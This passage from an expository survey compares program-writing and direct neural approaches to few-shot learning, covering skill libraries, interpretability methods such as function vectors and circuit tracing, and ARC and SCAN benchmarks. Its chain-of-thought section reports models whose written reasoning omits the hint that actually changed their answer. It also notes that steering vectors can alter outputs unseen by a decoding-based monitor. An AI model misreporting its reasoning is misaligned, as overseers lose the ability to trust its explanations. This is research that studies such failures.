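A library is supposed to help with the last problem by collecting functions as the system meets new tasks. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked the records of two mathematical systems to see whether this happens. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs that software can check and stores lemmas, which are small proven results, for later use. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas. The model was given 1,233 of them across the problems it solved, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

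TroVE writes Python functions for mathematics problems. It ended up with 15 functions and reused two of them, the tests for prime numbers and perfect squares. These two accounted for three correct reuses in 3,201 questions.

Both systems had reported better accuracy than earlier methods, so the gain probably came from something else. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question and takes a majority vote. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues kept the 15 attempts but blocked access to the library, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tried. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025), a baseline with no library also got 15 attempts and reached 24% accuracy, up from 12% in the original comparison. TroVE had reported 22%.

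LEGO-Prover might still have adapted old lemmas without copying them. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested this in *LLM Library Learning Fails* by measuring how much of each lemma's text appeared in later proofs. The lemmas in the prompt influenced individual proofs, but they were no more likely to appear in two different proofs than lemmas the prover had never received. Each LEGO-Prover attempt also cost about 6 to 14 times as much as an attempt by a simpler method, and LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared when both had the same budget.

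These results are strong evidence about the two systems, but they may be weaker evidence about libraries in general. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already covered most of what the questions had in common. Tasks that repeat the same operations offer more chances to reuse a library's functions. On the tasks in *SkillCraft* (2026), which repeat operations by design, models used their skills between 2.3 and 4.9 times on average.

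Programs for different robot tasks also share functions. In the ten robot programs examined in *ReSkill* (2026), 19% of 611 functions were identical to a function written for another task. For four tasks added later, the figure was 39% of 345 functions. These counts don't measure whether reusing code improved the results.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it controlled for extra attempts. It compared robot agents with a library to the same agents without one, and to three short attempts with the same total time. Grasping and control routines carried over to new tasks and even to a new simulator, but solutions to particular tasks did not.

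One task was to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, the program written by the language model Kimi-k3 set the gripper's angle from the object's recorded position, and the fingers landed on top of the banana in all ten trials. With the library, the program called a function from an earlier banana task. This function found the banana's long axis and pinched across it, and all ten trials succeeded.

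Some models made little use of their libraries. DeepSeek-v4-flash imported stored code in only 20% of its programs for the hardest group of tasks, and Gemini-3.6-flash called most of its skills only once. The library helped most when a model could already do some of the tasks without it, but reusing stored code also carried over any mistakes in it.

Adding more functions can also make a library worse. In an experiment in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), expanding small sets of skills to 202 skills lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points. This figure isn't typical, because the experiment used only cases in which every original skill had helped. Worse retrieval is a plausible reason for the drop. According to Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, retrieval often gets worse once a library holds tens to hundreds of skills, because new entries add wrong candidates faster than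 useful ones.

### Code or written instructions?

Many agents store their skills as text for a language model to follow. Li counts six things that researchers call skills, including programs, short written lessons, packages of instructions and code, and trained weights. A program can run without a language model, and a test can reject it before it enters the library. A written lesson works with almost any language model, but the only way to check it is to see whether later tasks go better.

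Jiang and colleagues point out that code gives the same output for the same input but breaks when something it relies on changes. A program that fills in a web form by looking for a field named "departure-input" fails if the site's designers rename the field. The instruction "fill in the departure field" would probably still work, but a model may interpret such an instruction differently each time. If a package contains both text and code and the two disagree, the agent has to choose which to follow.

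*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared text and code skills using 11 language models on app, office and data-science tasks. The agents wrote each skill as either a workflow note or a Python function, and based it on either a whole task or one subtask. Skills from whole tasks lowered average success by 1.2 percentage points for text and 4.1 for code. Skills from subtasks raised it by 1.9 points for text and 0.5 for code.

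Text did better in both cases, though breaking tasks down made at least as much difference. Gemini-3.1-Pro, by far the strongest model on the app tasks, was an exception. It scored 68.3% on them with no skills, 72.4% with subtask skills in text, and 77.5% with subtask skills in code. Stronger models may write better functions, but one model is limited evidence for that.

### Which steps should become code?

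A system can use different formats for different parts of a skill. SkillCompiler, which Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present in *Compile Away Uncertainty*, breaks a skill into small operations and chooses a format for each one separately. For each operation, it writes a contract that lists the inputs, the outputs, what must be true beforehand, what should be true afterwards, how to check this, and some guidance on carrying out the operation.

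An operation becomes code only if it meets all of these conditions:

- its inputs and outputs are explicit
- the procedure is clear
- the system can observe whether the preconditions hold
- the system can check the result independently
- the available tools are sufficient

The language model still handles everything else. In the mug example, counting would become code, and the model would judge the colour of a mug in shadow.

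SkillCompiler first looks for a stored program that fits the contract and the current situation. If it finds none, it writes one, tests it in isolation, and repairs it if necessary. If no version passes, the language model continues to perform the operation.

When a task fails, the system checks what each operation did against its contract and leaves alone any operation that passed. If an operation ran at the wrong time, the system changes its preconditions. If an operation received the wrong value, the system changes the connection between the steps. If a program didn't have the effect specified in its contract, the system sends it back for repair.

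Yang and colleagues tested SkillCompiler on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. It completed 98.3% of them, compared with 79.6% for the same language model without skills. About 55% of the programs it used served more than one skill, which is much more reuse than in LEGO-Prover or TroVE. About 11% of program calls failed, but very few tasks did, so most of the failed calls can't have made the whole task fail.

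When Yang and colleagues disabled the part of SkillCompiler that writes programs, success fell to 53.5%. The drop probably overstates the value of code, because the reduced system did far worse than the agent with no skills. This suggests that the rest of SkillCompiler lowers performance when it has no programs to run.

On LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, six language models scored between 26% and 42% without skills, and between 76% and 78% with SkillCompiler. With Gemini-3.8-Flash, the system averaged 0.45 model calls per question, so it must have answered at least 55% of the questions without calling the model. The six models' similar scores with SkillCompiler also suggest that performance depended mostly on the stored programs.

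Answers were also more consistent with skills. Across three runs with Gemini-3.8-Flash, 11% of questions got both right and wrong answers, compared with 19% without skills. It is less clear how well the programs would handle new kinds of problems, since Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests establish correctness only for the inputs and conditions they tried.

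## What can be read from a neural network that learns from examples?

When a language model shortens "Grace Brewster Hopper", it doesn't produce a log of named steps like the one for the mug program. But anyone with a copy of the weights can record every intermediate value, change one, and run the rest again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can measure a network exactly and repeat every experiment perfectly, yet typically don't know how it does a given task, which is odd for a science. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these numbers as steps that people can follow.

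Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network, the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, so for the last token

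$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds, and $a_{\ell j}$ is what head $j$ adds. After the final layer, this vector determines the probability of each possible next token. Because the contributions simply add up, researchers can remove one head's share, or insert a share from another run, and see what changes.

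### Matching and copying

The earliest explanation of in-context learning rests on the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern it finds earlier in the text. On the sequence "Ada Lovelace met Ada", it works like this:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" now carries a record of "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head compares the current token with these records and finds the match at "Lovelace".
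3. It copies "Lovelace" forward, which makes "Lovelace" more probable as the next token.

Copying alone would get the names task wrong. The text ends with an arrow, and an "A" follows both earlier arrows, so a pure match-and-copy rule would start the answer with "A". The program search also found this fixed-letter rule.

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that these heads were the main mechanism behind in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt reexamined the evidence in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). In small models, the heads had appeared during training just as the models got better at using context, and removing the heads undid some of the improvement. But "using context" meant predicting the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, which isn't the same as learning a task from examples.

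Yin and Steinhardt therefore measured few-shot accuracy directly in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average, which removed any information specific to the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the heads that also carry function vectors, the second mechanism researchers have proposed, were left intact. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more, and the gap grew with model size. On the older measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token with how well it predicts the 50th, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models.

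Induction heads and function-vector heads seem to be related. In one family of models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, and many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying is a step toward the more abstract mechanism.

### A vector that stands for the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few heads carry a compact summary of the task the examples demonstrate. To extract the summary for a task such as giving opposites, they proceeded as follows:

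1. They gave the model many prompts with example pairs and a new word, kept the prompts it answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer revealed the task. Then they inserted one head's average from step 1 and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They repeated this for every head and many tasks, and picked the heads with the largest average effect.
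4. They added up the averages of those heads for the task in question.

If $f(p)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$ after prompt $p$, $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, and $\bar a$ is a head's average, the effect in step 2 is

$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

and the function vector is the sum of $\bar a$ over the chosen heads. About 2% of the heads are enough, which means 10 of 448 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

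Todd and colleagues tested each vector by giving the model a new word with no examples and adding the vector about a third of the way up the layers. Over six tasks, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B and from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J. These figures count only words that the model gets right when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an opposite 68% of the time with the vector and almost never without it.

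Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference to a function, which specifies what the rest of the program should call but doesn't perform the task itself. Adding the vector in late layers has little effect, presumably because the layers that perform the task have already run. Finding the vector is therefore a little like learning that a program calls `shorten` without seeing how `shorten` works.

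Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, isolated each example's contribution by blocking attention so that the last token could draw on only that example and the new input. They extracted a separate vector for each example, and a weighted sum of these vectors came close to the full function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. When they mixed examples that fitted two rules with examples that fitted only one, the function-vector heads gave more weight to the unambiguous ones. If this carries over to the names task, a three-word name would count for more than another two-word name, as it does in program search. That is quite uncertain, because their main results come from a model with 2 billion parameters and tasks with one-token answers.

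Researchers still routinely study function vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) looks for the relevant attention heads in a different way, but tests the result the same way, by checking whether the vector triggers the task without examples.

### How readable are the vectors?

Researchers can try to decode a vector by feeding it through the model's own output step, which produces a list of the highest-scoring words. Todd and colleagues often found words typical of the task's answers. But a vector built from those words alone didn't work as well, so the list misses some of what the vector contains. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a simpler extraction method on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that even vectors with over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent lists. In Llama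 and Gemma models, adding a vector could change the answer while hardly changing what the same decoding found in the inner layers, so someone using this method to monitor a model could easily miss the change.

The vectors also depend on the format of the examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from English word pairs, French word pairs and multiple-choice questions, using models with up to 72 billion parameters. Vectors from the open-ended and multiple-choice formats were nearly at right angles, as unrelated vectors usually are. Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose output stayed similar across formats, and built "concept vectors" from those. The top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors did not overlap in any of the four models.

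The table gives an example from Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt mixes opposites with French translations and ends with "salty", and each vector should push the model towards the English opposite. The entries give the token whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
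| French word pairs | "su", part of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector evidently encodes the answer format as well as the idea of an opposite. Concept vectors are more stable but usually have a weaker effect, and the attention heads they come from are not the ones that contribute most to few-shot performance. So finding a clean representation of a concept inside a network is poor evidence that the network uses it to produce the answer.

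Nadaf reports much better transfer. On one Llama model, for example, the vectors for plurals, opposites and past tenses lost less than 10 points of accuracy on differently worded prompts. The two results may well be compatible. Nadaf's prompts stayed in English, and each contained a keyword such as "antonym", so the prompt already identified the task. Opiełka and colleagues changed the language or the type of question, and their prompts favoured a different task.

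The vectors also fail in some cases. In Nadaf's experiments, the vector for naming a word's category worked 90% of the time in one model and 9% in another. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 models did not perform tasks when given function vectors without examples. It also reports that the vectors tend to capture only part of a task that combines independent subtasks. The names task is arguably such a task, since it needs an initial and a surname.

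### Tracing a single answer

Function vectors identify the task but not the steps that lead to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic try to recover those steps. Single neurons are hard to label because each one usually responds to many unrelated things, so they train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of millions of "features". Typically, at most a few hundred features are active on any one token. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes.

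The method then draws a graph for one prompt and one output token. Each node is an active feature, an input token, a possible output or an error term, and each edge measures how much one node adds to another. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph for this completion has three main paths, which run through features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each of these feeds features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and those in turn feed a feature that promotes "DAG". These paths recognisably do the job of `initial` in the names program.

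Arithmetic looks less like a program. To add 36 and 59, Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several paths at once. One computes that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Others estimate the sum at around 92, which together with the final 5 gives 95.

Ameisen and colleagues check such graphs by changing features and observing the output. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph had the right general structure but didn't predict the exact number.

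### How much does the trace leave out?

A strict test of the substitute is to run the model with it in place of the original MLPs. With 10 million features, the 18-layer model's substitute led to the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts left out tokens that the model had predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the match is probably better on ordinary text. The substitute's average error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku, a much more capable model, even with 30 million features for Haiku.

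When Ameisen and colleagues study a single prompt, they add error terms to their replacement model so that its output always matches the original model's. Because this match is built in, it isn't evidence that the replacement model's steps are right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that reproduce only a model's outputs from those that also reproduce its intermediate steps, and only the second kind describes how the model works.

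Ameisen and colleagues tested the steps by making the same small changes in the corrected version and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

The method also takes the attention pattern as given, so it tracks what information moved between tokens but not why the heads moved it. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by directing attention. This is a serious gap for few-shot learning, because the function-vector heads work by selecting which examples to draw on.

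Even the part that the method does capture is usually too large to read, since a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning makes the graph smaller at the expense of completeness, a score for how much of the input to the important nodes comes from identified features rather than error terms. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
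|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 27 nodes, but that version leaves a good deal unexplained. It also covers one token of one answer.

Other groups can now check this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws such graphs for models with public weights, and describes them as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

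### What the model writes about its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This is by far the easiest thing to read and needs no access to the weights. It is also part of the computation, because each new token depends on the text so far. But the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer. If Haiku explained 36 + 59 by saying that it added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, the arithmetic would be correct, but the explanation wouldn't describe the parallel paths in the graph.

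Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model usually answers B to a multiple-choice question, but usually answers C when told that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model then justifies C on the merits without mentioning the professor, its reasoning is unfaithful because it omits the hint that changed the answer.

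The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint switches 60 of 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 24 of those 60, the score is 40%. Dividing by all 200 would give 12%, but would include 140 questions on which the hint had no visible effect. Models also change their answers by chance, so the researchers have to repeat the questions without the hint. If 10 of the 60 answers would have made the same switch anyway, the hint accounts for only about 50.

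A low score is strong evidence that the reasoning omits real influences, but a high score is weaker evidence that it includes them, because the test covers only the hints that the testers planted. For example, a model might mention a professor's opinion every time but never mention its tendency to pick the longest option.

Earlier studies found that a model's written reasoning is often unfaithful to its internal computation, and Barez concludes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that this reasoning needs to be checked against the model's internals. The paper is a research agenda and adds no test of its own, but it proposes a sensible standard for explanations, which is whether they help an expert notice a mistake. In its main example, a model attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because this is common in the patient's age group. A doctor who is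 told this and knows that the patient is an exception can reject the diagnosis, but an explanation that only made the diagnosis sound convincing would do harm.

Written reasoning is probably more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. If a calculation is too long for one pass through the layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Researchers can test whether the model uses a written result by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If the answer stays the same, the model wasn't relying on that result.

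A program doesn't need such a test because Python runs the text of `shorten`, so the line a person reads is the line that produces the output. A model's weights also produce its output, but a weight means very little by itself, while a program is made of words and operations that people can follow. A model's written reasoning is more like the comments in a program, which may be accurate and helpful but can be wrong without affecting the result.

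### Predicting the next input

For programs, the test of understanding was whether a person could predict the output for a new input. The same test can be applied to a language model that has seen the two original examples and is then given "Ludwig van Beethoven". A function vector could help confirm that the model is shortening names, but it wouldn't show whether the model treats "Beethoven" or "van Beethoven" as the surname, which a person would need to know to predict the output.

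A circuit graph for "Grace Brewster Hopper" might identify the features that selected "Hopper". But the "van" in "Ludwig van Beethoven" could activate other features, so that name needs a new graph, which can be drawn only after running the model on it. Ameisen and colleagues get a more general picture of how a model adds small numbers by combining the features active across 10,000 sums, which is possible because the domain is narrow. Across all kinds of text, many of the strongest connections they find are between features that are never active together, so these connections have no effect on what the model does.

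If the model writes that it keeps the last word of a name, the user still has to run it to find out whether it does so for "Ludwig van Beethoven". The user can tell from the code of `shorten`, without running it, that the result will be "L. Beethoven", though the model may well write "L. van Beethoven", which is better.

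## Which approach gets more few-shot problems right?

A language model may well do better than the short program on "Ludwig van Beethoven", but one name isn't enough to compare the two approaches. The cleanest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained two copies of the same language model on the same puzzles, one to write programs (induction) and the other to give the answer directly (transduction).

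### One base model, two kinds of output

An ARC puzzle usually gives two to five pairs of coloured grids as examples. Only a few hundred puzzles are public, which isn't many for training a neural network, so Li and colleagues made more. They wrote 100 Python programs by hand, each solving one of ARC's training puzzles. They gave each program an English description and a second function that generates new input grids. A language model recombined these descriptions into new ones and wrote code to match. Running that code produced the grids for 100,000 new puzzles, each with a known solution program.

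Both copies of Llama 3.1 8B saw the example pairs and the new input. The training loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the transductive copy gave to the correct output grid, or that the inductive copy gave to the program that had generated the puzzle. A probability of 1/8 for the right answer gives a loss of 3 bits and a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, so training pushes each copy towards the right answer. The inductive loss is a little unfair, because a program that does the same thing but is written differently counts as a mistake during training and as correct in the test.

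To answer a test puzzle, the transductive copy searches for the grid to which it assigns the highest probability. The inductive copy samples 2,048 programs, keeps those that fit the examples, and picks one of their outputs at random. The combined system tries induction first and uses the transductive answer only if no program fits. This order matters because running a program on the examples can show that it is wrong, and there is no similar check for a predicted grid.

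The table gives the percentage of 400 public validation puzzles that each system solved in two tries. GPT-4o-mini wrote the code for the training puzzles in both rows.

| Model that wrote the puzzle descriptions | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
| GPT-4o-mini, which is cheaper | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |

Induction, which writes programs, solves more problems than transduction on the dataset with better descriptions, but fewer on the one with cheaper descriptions. Better descriptions raised induction's score by nearly 8 points and transduction's by less than 2.

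With the better data, the combined system solved about 31 more puzzles than induction alone. Transduction solved 61 puzzles in total, so roughly half of the puzzles it solved were ones that induction had missed.

Any two networks will solve somewhat different puzzles by luck. To rule out luck as the explanation for the difference between inductive and transductive networks, Li and colleagues trained many copies of each from different random starting points. Copies of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, but there was little overlap between the two kinds. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.4% of the time.

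Both copies learn from the same underlying functions, so in theory they should give the same answers with unlimited training data. The gap that Li and colleagues measured therefore reflects the size of these models and the amount of training they had, and it could well shrink in larger ones.

### Which puzzles suit each method?

Programs did better when a puzzle needed exact calculation or several ideas in combination. Some of this follows from the form of the output. The transductive model writes a grid one cell at a time, and a 30-by-30 grid has 900 cells. If each cell were right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the whole grid would be right with probability

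$$0.999^{900} \approx 0.41$$

A program that repeats a pattern correctly in one corner of the grid will usually repeat it correctly everywhere.

Transduction did better on puzzles about how things look. Li and colleagues also trained later versions of their models on more puzzles and tested them on ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles grouped by the single concept they illustrate. Induction was better at counting, and transduction was better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal than vertical. "More horizontal" is awkward to code because a programmer has to decide what it means for an irregular blob. Transduction did well on ConceptARC overall, perhaps because the ability to combine several concepts doesn't help with puzzles that have only one.

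The ARC puzzles that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for the models. All the models beat the human average on the fifth of puzzles that people solve least often, but did worse than people on the fifth that people find easiest. Some rules are short in Python but hard to spot by eye, while others are obvious to anyone who has handled objects but tedious to write down.

Of the programs that fit the examples, 9% gave the wrong output on the test input. About half of these came from puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have corrected them. A wrong program that fits does extra harm in the combined system, because it prevents the transductive model from answering.

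### What more data and computation changed

To scale up, Li and colleagues then wrote 60 more programs by hand for puzzles their models still struggled with, and generated 200,000 puzzles from the full set of 160. A second dataset of 400,000 puzzles combined these with all their earlier puzzles and 100,000 from another source. They also gave the transductive model test-time training, which briefly adjusts the network's weights on each new puzzle before it answers. They sampled the inductive model 10,000 times per puzzle for the first row below and 20,000 times for the second, and took a majority vote in both.

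| Training puzzles | Induction | Transduction | Transduction with test-time training | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 30.5% | 19.3% | 29.8% | 43.3% |
| 400,000 | 38.0% | 29.1% | 39.3% | 54.4% |

Li and colleagues published the 54.4% result at ICLR 2025. In a later version, they had the transductive model answer several altered copies of each puzzle and picked the grid that was most probable across the copies. This raised the transductive model's score to 43% and the combined system's to 56.75%. The average person scores 60.2% on the same puzzles, and the best people score 97.8%.

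Test-time training roughly erased the lead that programs had in the first row. The second row is not a controlled comparison, because the 100,000 puzzles from the other source had no Python solutions, so only the transductive model could learn from them. In both rows, the combined system beat either method alone by a wide margin. Akyürek and colleagues, who developed a better form of test-time training, also found that combining systems helped. Their system scored 47.1% alone and 61.9% when combined with Li and colleagues' two models, slightly above the average person's score.

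Induction also needed more computation. For ARC's private test, which limits computation, Li and colleagues had to sample fewer than 400 programs and leave out test-time training. Induction then solved only 4% of the private puzzles, compared with 18% for transduction and 19% for the two combined. The same reduced system scored 36.5% on the public puzzles, so the public scores in the tables probably overestimate performance on unseen puzzles.

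This may not count as learning from a few examples, since the models trained on up to 400,000 puzzles. Li and colleagues reply that the real training data is the 160 programs they wrote by hand, and the rest is computation. That seems a fair description of the human effort, but the system doesn't get better at new puzzles by solving them, and the handwritten programs supplied much of the knowledge it uses. It also had a Python library for common tasks such as finding objects and detecting symmetry.

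### Spreadsheets favoured programs

In 2017, Devlin and colleagues found that a network that wrote programs solved 81% of 205 real spreadsheet tasks, while a nearly identical network that wrote the outputs directly solved 53%.

Most of the program writer's lead came from checking its programs against the examples. It proposed 100 programs per task, and the system ran the most probable one that fitted the examples. When it could propose only one, it did about as well as the direct network. The direct network gained nothing from a wider search because it could not tell which of its candidates were good.

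The scoring also favoured programs, since a task counted only if all six outputs were right. When Devlin and colleagues scored each output separately, the gap fell from 28 points to 10. The direct network got some outputs right and others wrong on 33% of tasks, compared with fewer than 10% for the program writer, because a program with the wrong rule tends to fail on every output. The program is therefore the better choice for filling a whole column without checking it, but if the user checks each suggestion, the direct network is more competitive than its 53% score suggests.

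Users make typing mistakes in their examples, and one of the paper's test cases turns "john Smith" into "Smith, Jhn". Excel's FlashFill solved 92% of the clean tasks, but one or two wrong characters in the examples made it fail on nearly all of them. It looks for a program that reproduces every example exactly, and no sensible program produces "Jhn". Both neural networks lost only about 2 points for each wrong character. The program writer tolerated the errors because the system accepted the program whose outputs differed from the examples by the fewest characters. Tolerance for mistakes therefore depends on how strictly a system checks programs against the examples, and a system can tolerate mistakes while still producing readable code.

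Devlin and colleagues found that one approach did better and Li and colleagues didn't, most likely because their tasks differed. A small language of text operations covers most of what people do with spreadsheet columns, so a short program nearly always exists. For many ARC puzzles, the program is long or hard to state. The spreadsheet networks were also tiny by current standards and learned only from randomly generated programs, so the one that predicted outputs directly had not been trained on real names or addresses.

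Li and Ellis (2024) returned to spreadsheet tasks with much larger models in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*. They didn't test direct prediction, so their results only help show how well models can do by writing programs. Language models with no special training did poorly when given examples without a description in words. After training on synthetic tasks, a 33-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs that solved 82% of a difficult set of text-editing tasks, while FlashFill solved 33%.

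FlashFill's drop from 92% to 33% is a good reason to be careful with any single benchmark. Its engineers had developed it on the same tasks that Devlin and colleagues used. FlashFill++, a later symbolic tool, can generate a correct program for nearly all of the difficult tasks, compared with 88% for the language model. A well-designed small programming language is therefore still very hard to outperform on text editing.

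Python covers tasks that the small language can't express. Li and Ellis report one program that numbers the lines of a poem and another that expands "NY" to "New York" using a table of states, which the model wrote into the code from what it learned in training.

The models almost never got the program right on the first attempt and needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes per task on a GPU. They also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 76% after training on tasks from the same collection as the test, but only 59% after training on easier tasks from a different one. Running the model on unsolved tasks of the new kind, then training it on the ones it solved, recovered about 10 points.

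An enumerative search fails when the shortest correct program is too long, so a user can tell roughly which tasks it can't solve. Li and Ellis found that program length was a poor predictor of their model's failures. The best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the correct program given the examples, and they couldn't explain what makes that probability high or low. Users can therefore read the programs such a system produces but can't predict which tasks it will solve.

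### Made-up languages and systematic rules

Someone who learns what "dax" means can immediately follow "dax twice". For decades, critics argued that neural networks can't do this reliably, which would be a serious weakness in few-shot learning. Researchers test this ability with small artificial languages.

In SCAN, the best-known of these tests, commands translate into actions, so "walk left twice" becomes "LTURN WALK LTURN WALK". A few rewrite rules cover the whole language, such as the rule that "x twice" means doing x and then doing x again.

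Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a network to write such rules from examples. The system samples a complete set of rules, runs it on 100 examples, and samples again if any example fails. They compared it with two versions of a network that translates commands directly. The first had the same training as the rule-writing network, on millions of random languages. The second, from earlier work, was trained only on reshuffled versions of SCAN. The table gives the percentage of test commands each system translated correctly.

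| Test | Rules with search | Rules, first attempt only | Direct, broad training | Direct, training on SCAN variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection of commands | 100 | 13.3 | 0.88 | not tested |
| New uses of "jump" | 100 | 3.5 | 0.51 | 99.95 |
| New uses of "around right" | 100 | 0 | 0.03 | 98.71 |
| Outputs longer than any in training | 100 | 0 | 0.04 | 16.64 |

As in the spreadsheet tasks, checking candidates against the examples accounted for most of the improvement. Rules without search did nearly as badly as direct translation. Searching without a good network, by trying rule sets in a fixed order, solved nothing. But Nye and colleagues gave their system some help by adjusting the random training languages so that SCAN's own grammar was among the possibilities.

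The last row is the best argument for explicit rules. Training examples had at most 22 actions, and test examples had 24 to 48. A correct rule for "twice" works at any length, but the direct network failed on most of the long outputs, even though it had handled new words almost perfectly.

The method also worked on number words in real languages. The system was given a language's basic number words and some examples of how they combine, and had to work out what other number words mean. Nye and colleagues had designed the training languages after studying English, Spanish and Chinese numbers, and they tested the system on those three languages and six others. The rule writer beat the direct network in all nine. In Japanese it scored 100% against 46%, with rules that work for any number up to 99,999,999. In Greek the scores were closer, at 94.5% and 89%. French and Vietnamese were harder for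 both systems, and the rule writer scored about 75% in French and 70% in Vietnamese.

Those results, which made direct prediction look hopeless for this kind of task, came from one particular network. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard transformer with no explicit rules and got very different results. They trained it on a long series of small tasks, each with its own random grammar, a few examples, and a new command to translate. Because the grammar kept changing, memorising translations didn't help, and the network had to learn to work out meanings from each task's examples.

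Lake and Baroni then gave 25 people and the network the same test, with 14 example commands in an invented language and 10 new ones to carry out. People gave the correct output 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human errors into the network's training to see whether it could imitate people, which partly explains its mistakes. When it always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right. These results come from the most systematic of ten training runs, so they show that such a network can perform this well, but not that it reliably will.

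On a very similar test, also with 14 examples and 10 new commands, Nye and colleagues' rule-writing model had scored 98.75%, while their network that predicted answers directly had scored 25%. So with the right training, a direct network can match explicit rules on this kind of test, and the 25% was weak evidence against direct prediction in general.

Lake and Baroni also report error rates below 1% on parts of SCAN and of COGS, a similar test that uses English sentences. Those parts test generalisation to new words and new combinations of words, but not to new sentence structures, where explicit rules did best. According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, which builds on this work, the same ability to combine new concepts appears in large language models trained only on ordinary text. It is less clear why, since those models were not trained on a stream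 of small grammars.

### Where ARC stands in 2026

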